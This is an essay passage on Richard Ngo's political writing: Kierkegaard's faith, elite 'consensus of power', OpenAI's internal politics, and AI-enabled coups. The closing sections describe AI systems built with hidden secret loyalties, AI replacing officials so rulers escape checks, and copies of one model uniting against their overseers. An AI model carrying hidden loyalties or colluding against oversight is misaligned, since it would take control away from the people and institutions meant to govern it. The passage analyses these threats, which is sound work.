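*Fear and Trembling* contrasts Abraham with the tragic hero. Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter for the good of the state, and everyone can understand why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Søren Kierkegaard* entry explains that such a hero can justify his actions publicly, whereas Abraham cannot. Killing Isaac would serve no public cause, and all Abraham could say is that God is testing him. Washington, Churchill, Gandhi and Navalny all explained themselves in public by appealing to values their audiences shared,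 so people could understand their causes and rally to them. This puts them much closer to Agamemnon than to Abraham, whose cause nobody could have rallied to.

Ngo also takes Abraham's faith to be absurd because Abraham believes, against all reason, that things will turn out well. Adams (1990), in *The Knight of Faith*, points out that *Fear and Trembling* explicitly distinguishes the absurd from the improbable. On his reading, the absurdity lies mainly in what Abraham does, which is to give Isaac up with all his strength and, at the same time, gladly accept him back. Adams grants that on the way up the mountain Abraham seems to believe both that he will lose Isaac and that he will keep him. But on the way down Abraham no longer expects to lose Isaac and is still a knight of faith, so the contradictory beliefs can't be the essence of faith.

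In *The Aesthetic as Mirror of Faith in Kierkegaard's Fear and Trembling*, Schönbaumsfeld calls the relation between resignation and faith one of the most intractable issues in the field. The usual reading treats resignation as the first step towards faith. She objects that this seems to give the knight two inconsistent beliefs.

Ngo's knight of resignation is also gloomier than Kierkegaard's. In *Fear and Trembling*, a young man gives up a princess he can never marry, but he keeps loving her and finds peace in his resignation. The knight of faith goes further by trusting in God's promises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses are for this life. Ngo replaces trust in God with trust in other people, but a protester's fellow citizens have made her no promises.

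Even Kierkegaard's own view is uncertain, because he wrote *Fear and Trembling* in the voice of Johannes de silentio, an invented author who says he cannot understand Abraham. Ngo may still be right about politics, but his idea of faith as a way of coordinating people gets little support from Kierkegaard.

Another reader brought up Albert Camus, who criticised Kierkegaard's leap in *The Myth of Sisyphus*. In the reader's summary, Camus thought that people need no ultimate leap of faith and can believe life has no meaning without being unhappy. This suggests a fourth type that Ngo leaves out, someone who expects nothing but carries on without despair. She would be as dependable as the knight of resignation and might think more clearly about how to succeed, though she might inspire fewer people than the knight of faith.

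### The postscript

Six months after publishing the essay, Ngo added a postscript and changed the last sentence. He had become hesitant about how much the essay focused on popular revolt. He wrote that marching against an oppressive government can be admirable, but is also "very mob-like" and doesn't ensure that the next regime will be better, as many Iranian revolutionaries painfully learned. He is now more interested in faith directed at building a just, well-governed coalition, although he isn't yet sure what he means by that.

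Building a coalition requires much less faith than joining a sudden march, because coalition members can meet, make promises and see who keeps them before anyone has to risk her life.

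## AI and political power in Ngo's other work, and a rival account

Ngo had started writing about coalitions before he added the postscript. In March 2025, a month after the essay, he published a sequel about how members of an elite act together without anyone directing them. He explains this with the "consensus of power", a term he took from the writer Ben Landau-Taylor. It means the norms that are common knowledge among a ruling elite, with the more powerful members counting for more. These norms include which factions to favour and which opinions are respectable.

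A norm like this can survive even if most of the elite dislike it. Suppose a newspaper editor doesn't mind a colleague's unfashionable opinion, but expects other people to punish him for standing by her because they fear punishment themselves if they let it pass. He keeps his distance, and anyone watching concludes that the norm still holds. Kuran's preference falsification works similarly, but Ngo is describing powerful people who take positions on many connected issues at once. He admits that threshold models apply much less well here and he doesn't yet know how to model the process formally.

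### Consensus and conspiracy

A conspiracy has leaders who can plan several moves ahead and keep everyone to the plan, but the followers have to trust them, and one leaked document can end it. A consensus of power has nobody to expose. Ngo's example is the American press. He argues that thousands of editors each guessed what their peers would approve of, and produced coverage almost as uniform as if a single official had told them which stories to avoid. Critics could have challenged such an official directly.

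This also makes a consensus slow to correct itself. People back a position only once they know that others will, so somebody has to take a risk first, and that usually takes a conspicuous failure. Ngo thinks leading Democrats wanted Joe Biden to give up his 2024 campaign but wouldn't say so until his poor debate performance made it safe, and then they all said it at once. He adds that conspirators would have replaced Biden with someone more electable than Kamala Harris, whereas a consensus could settle only on the most prominent candidate. This is weak evidence against a conspiracy, because Harris was already on the ticket and conspirators might also have found her the easiest replacement.

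Ngo thinks politically skilled people mistake conformists for believers, so they overestimate how stable a consensus is and try to nudge it when they could replace it. In his AI example, most advocates of AI governance tried to sound reasonable in Washington and made no plans for a rapid shift in opinion. After ChatGPT came out, outsiders, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky and the campaign group Future of Life Institute, brought AI risk into mainstream politics.

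In a short history of power, the sequel also says that people lived for most of history under a consensus of force, in which influence depended on soldiers. Liberalism restrained force, and a consensus of culture took over, in which influence depends on spreading ideas. Social pressure is much less destructive than war, but people who rely on it can lose touch with reality, because nothing physical tests their beliefs. Ngo thinks modern communications have made cultural power as dangerous as force became with modern armies. He wants a new liberalism that can restrain cultural power without starting another culture war. He calls this a hard problem and doesn't solve it in the sequel.

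One reader objected that scholars in the humanities had covered all this long ago, since every country's ruling class comes out of institutions that teach people to think alike. Ngo replied that he wasn't surprised to be reinventing ideas, but doubted that the existing ones would give him what he wanted, including concepts built on game theory. Other readers pointed him to economists and political scientists who already use game theory in this way. The idea is old, and until Ngo has a formal model it's hard to say what his version adds.

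Readers also found the examples partisan. Nearly all of them concern American progressives, and Ngo borrows heavily from Curtis Yarvin, an anti-democratic blogger who calls the press and universities "the cathedral". Ngo calls people who uphold a consensus "apparatchiks", after Soviet party officials. A reader objected that those officials got their power from a party, while Western activists get theirs from people who freely choose to join them. Ngo had written in the post that leaving out "wokeness" would have felt dishonest, because it was the main example in his mind. He told another critic that Yarvin deserved some credit for predicting that the consensus would go wrong. The critic answered that such a prediction is always safe, and cited McCarthyism and Lysenkoism, the Soviet campaign against genetics. Those cases suggest that the mechanism doesn't depend on any one ideology. Ngo warns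 that populists could go equally wrong, but he has tested the mechanism mainly on people he disagrees with.

### Anarchy, concentration and automated countries

Ngo dealt with AI directly in a talk he published the same month. He had given it in 2024 at a conference for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He argued that people who worry about AI have two fears. Some fear anarchy, in which AI lets a handful of terrorists make a biological weapon that once required a leading biologist, so they want central control over AI companies and their models. Others fear concentration of power, in which whoever controls the AI can shape how a whole country uses it, so they want AI spread widely.

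Each group's remedy is roughly what the other group fears. Ngo leans towards the second group but finds both fears reasonable, and he takes the US Constitution as a model because its framers had to guard against both. He thinks an agency that can veto new models would not be enough, and wants AI regulation to have checks and balances that get stronger as AI becomes more important. He also proposes governing with AI, for instance by asking an AI system for a neutral opinion in a political dispute, though he said he didn't yet know what this would look like.

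Ngo associated the fear of anarchy with Democrats and the fear of concentration with Republicans and Elon Musk. A reader pointed out that the American left has a tradition of breaking up powerful companies and could easily come to fear concentrated AI too.

In July 2025 Ngo argued that right-wing politics is best equipped to deal with AI. He compared the human economy to a small country that opens its borders to a much larger one. Such a country gets richer at first but gradually loses control, as humans would to companies run by AI systems. A country can therefore prosper while its citizens become worse off. At the extreme, Ngo wrote, a fully automated country could flourish without benefiting any of the humans in it. He concluded that governments should protect their economies and put their own citizens first.

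A liberal reader replied that only liberalism has a chance of producing a stable consensus, because people who disagree can live under it peacefully, while the alternatives rely on coercion or majority rule and lose legitimacy as the stakes rise. On this view, a government must justify every freedom it takes away, although AGI might justify some restrictions. Another reader thought AGI would undermine liberalism. Liberalism lets people with different values trade instead of fight, but an AI system that doesn't need human labour has no reason to trade. Nationalism has a similar weakness, though, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to put them first, whatever its ideology.

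### Fear and silence at OpenAI

In 2026 Ngo wrote about an elite he had belonged to, at OpenAI. The company's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Hundreds of employees and managers threatened to quit unless he came back, and he returned within days, as Goldman recalled in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024). According to Ngo, the board acted because of Altman's "deceptive behavior", and several senior safety researchers pushed hard to bring him back because they were scared of losing their influence. Ngo says that fear of executives governed many of his own actions at OpenAI, and that others kept the company's misbehaviour secret because they feared agreements that forbade them to criticise it.

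The researchers in this account resemble Singh's officers, though Ngo doesn't make the comparison there. The board had the formal authority, but its decision could stand only if staff expected one another to accept it. Anyone who sided with the board risked having to work for Altman after supporting his removal. Staff may also have backed him because they liked him or wanted to protect their shares. Ngo is describing other people's motives, though his account is more credible because it includes his own failings.

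If those researchers hoped to keep their influence, they seem to have gained little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". He had no inside view of the boardroom dispute, but thought Altman and the company's president had been consolidating power since it happened. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, and OpenAI later dissolved it.

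Ngo was writing because Paul Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company's safety practices. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation announced that he had also joined the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI and become a non-voting observer on the company's board. Ngo posted his objection under Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). He called Christiano a brilliant researcher and acknowledged that Christiano wrote openly about humanity losing control to AI. But Ngo could not find any public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's earlier years there, and he expected the appointment mainly to help the company deflect criticism. Ngo also gave up his membership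 of Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups.

Ngo makes the longer case in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), a history of alignment research at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He argues that researchers joined these companies to make AI safer and ended up doing much of the work that made it more powerful. They could always argue that a given advance would help safety in the end, and almost nobody publicly challenged a colleague who misused that argument. Ngo calls this culture "pragmatic alignment", and uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goal. He isn't sure that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that a community that can't hold people to account for misusing such arguments shouldn't have great power.

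In one of his examples, Altman used to argue for moving quickly because, if researchers held back while computer chips kept improving, the eventual jump in AI capabilities would be more sudden and more dangerous. Ngo accepted this without question until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make the problem worse. Ngo also found that he had once downvoted a LessWrong post calling for more criticism of AI companies, seemingly because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

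### Answers to Ngo's account

Christiano had already defended some of this work, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped develop. The method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which raters preferred a small model trained this way to one more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. The evaluator Beth Barnes replied that this result probably overstates the method's value, because the training had fitted the small model to the raters' tastes. Ngo conceded that the true advantage could be much smaller, but he still found it suspect that Christiano's defence left the result out.

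Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave the fullest answer in the comments on *What just happened?*. He said he would have made many of Christiano's choices, and should rethink his career if they had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had counted the harms and assumed the benefits were close to zero. Marks wrote that today's models could do far more damage than they do, and that they reason in text people can read. Ngo replied that much of this was luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would otherwise have happened. If so, Ngo can't show that the research did net harm either, and his main remaining charge is self-deception.

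That charge is hard to test. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that ordinary mistakes explain most of what Ngo describes. Ngo has said that if he can't specify the mechanisms more precisely, that failure should count heavily against the concept.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff gave some independent evidence of silence elsewhere in a comment on Ngo's post. They recalled that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and that the pressure came from middle managers worried about the company's reputation, not from the top. This is close to what Ngo means by a consensus of power.

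Ngo's remedy is for people to resign and say why. He argues that resigning is simple and easy to verify, so it becomes common knowledge. Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether someone who stays is arguing from the inside or just going along. But Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, pointed out in a comment on Ngo's post that people who refuse such jobs at the start get almost no credit. Kokotajlo's resignation drew attention because he had worked at OpenAI.

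Leaving may also achieve little if too few people do it. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, the safety side won only two of the main political fights at OpenAI, and it may have too few people who share its values at the AI companies to win more. One win, stopping OpenAI from becoming fully independent of its nonprofit, required pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general. The reply suggests pledges that take effect only once enough employees have signed. This would address the problem in the threshold model, since nobody would have to go first.

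### Replacing the people who could refuse

At OpenAI, staff had leverage because the company couldn't run without them. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in a 2025 report that AI could take similar leverage away from soldiers and officials. Rulers and coup plotters have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group would use advanced AI to do that work instead.

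The report describes three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which stays hidden until the systems are running an army or a ministry. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

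Ordinary executive power arguably offers an easier route than secretly corrupting an AI model. An elected leader can already appoint loyalists, declare emergencies and put pressure on courts. But each of these steps depends on officials who go along with it. If the leader can replace them with obedient AI systems, this route becomes easier too.

Singh's account of coups applies as long as soldiers and officials can refuse. It should apply less as AI replaces them, though that is an inference from the two accounts. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each officer joins whichever side he expects to control more than half of the armed forces. If every unit is human, a coup against the ruler needs just over half of them. If AI systems loyal to the ruler make up 40% of the forces, the plotters need more than 83% of the human units, so an officer who expects even a fifth of his colleagues to stay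 loyal should stay loyal himself. Once those AI systems make up half of the forces, the plotters can't get a majority even if every human unit rebels.

The same arithmetic can help plotters. A general whose own machines make up 40% of the forces needs only about one in six of the human units. So AI could decide a coup without replacing everyone, and while the machines are in the minority, the result still depends on what officers expect of one another. Secret loyalties would complicate this, because nobody could be sure whose side the machines were on. A plotter would also have a new way of making a fact, and might even win by falsely announcing that the army's AI obeyed him.

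Ngo's sequel argues that even an emperor with absolute formal power has limited attention, so he depends on courtiers who decide what reaches him and which of his orders take effect. An AI system that could read every report and check every order would free him from that dependence. This is also a difficulty for Ngo's idea of governing with AI, because officials who are advised by an AI system can still refuse orders, but that check is lost if the system replaces them.

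Engineers could build AI systems to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the lost protection. But thousands of copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey, so there would be no gradual cascade of defections. In a reply to Marks under *What just happened?*, Ngo worries about what such copies might do on their own behalf. He compares people overseeing AI to a British governor of India who is hugely outnumbered and stays in control only while the Indians remain divided. He thinks copies of one model could unite much more easily.
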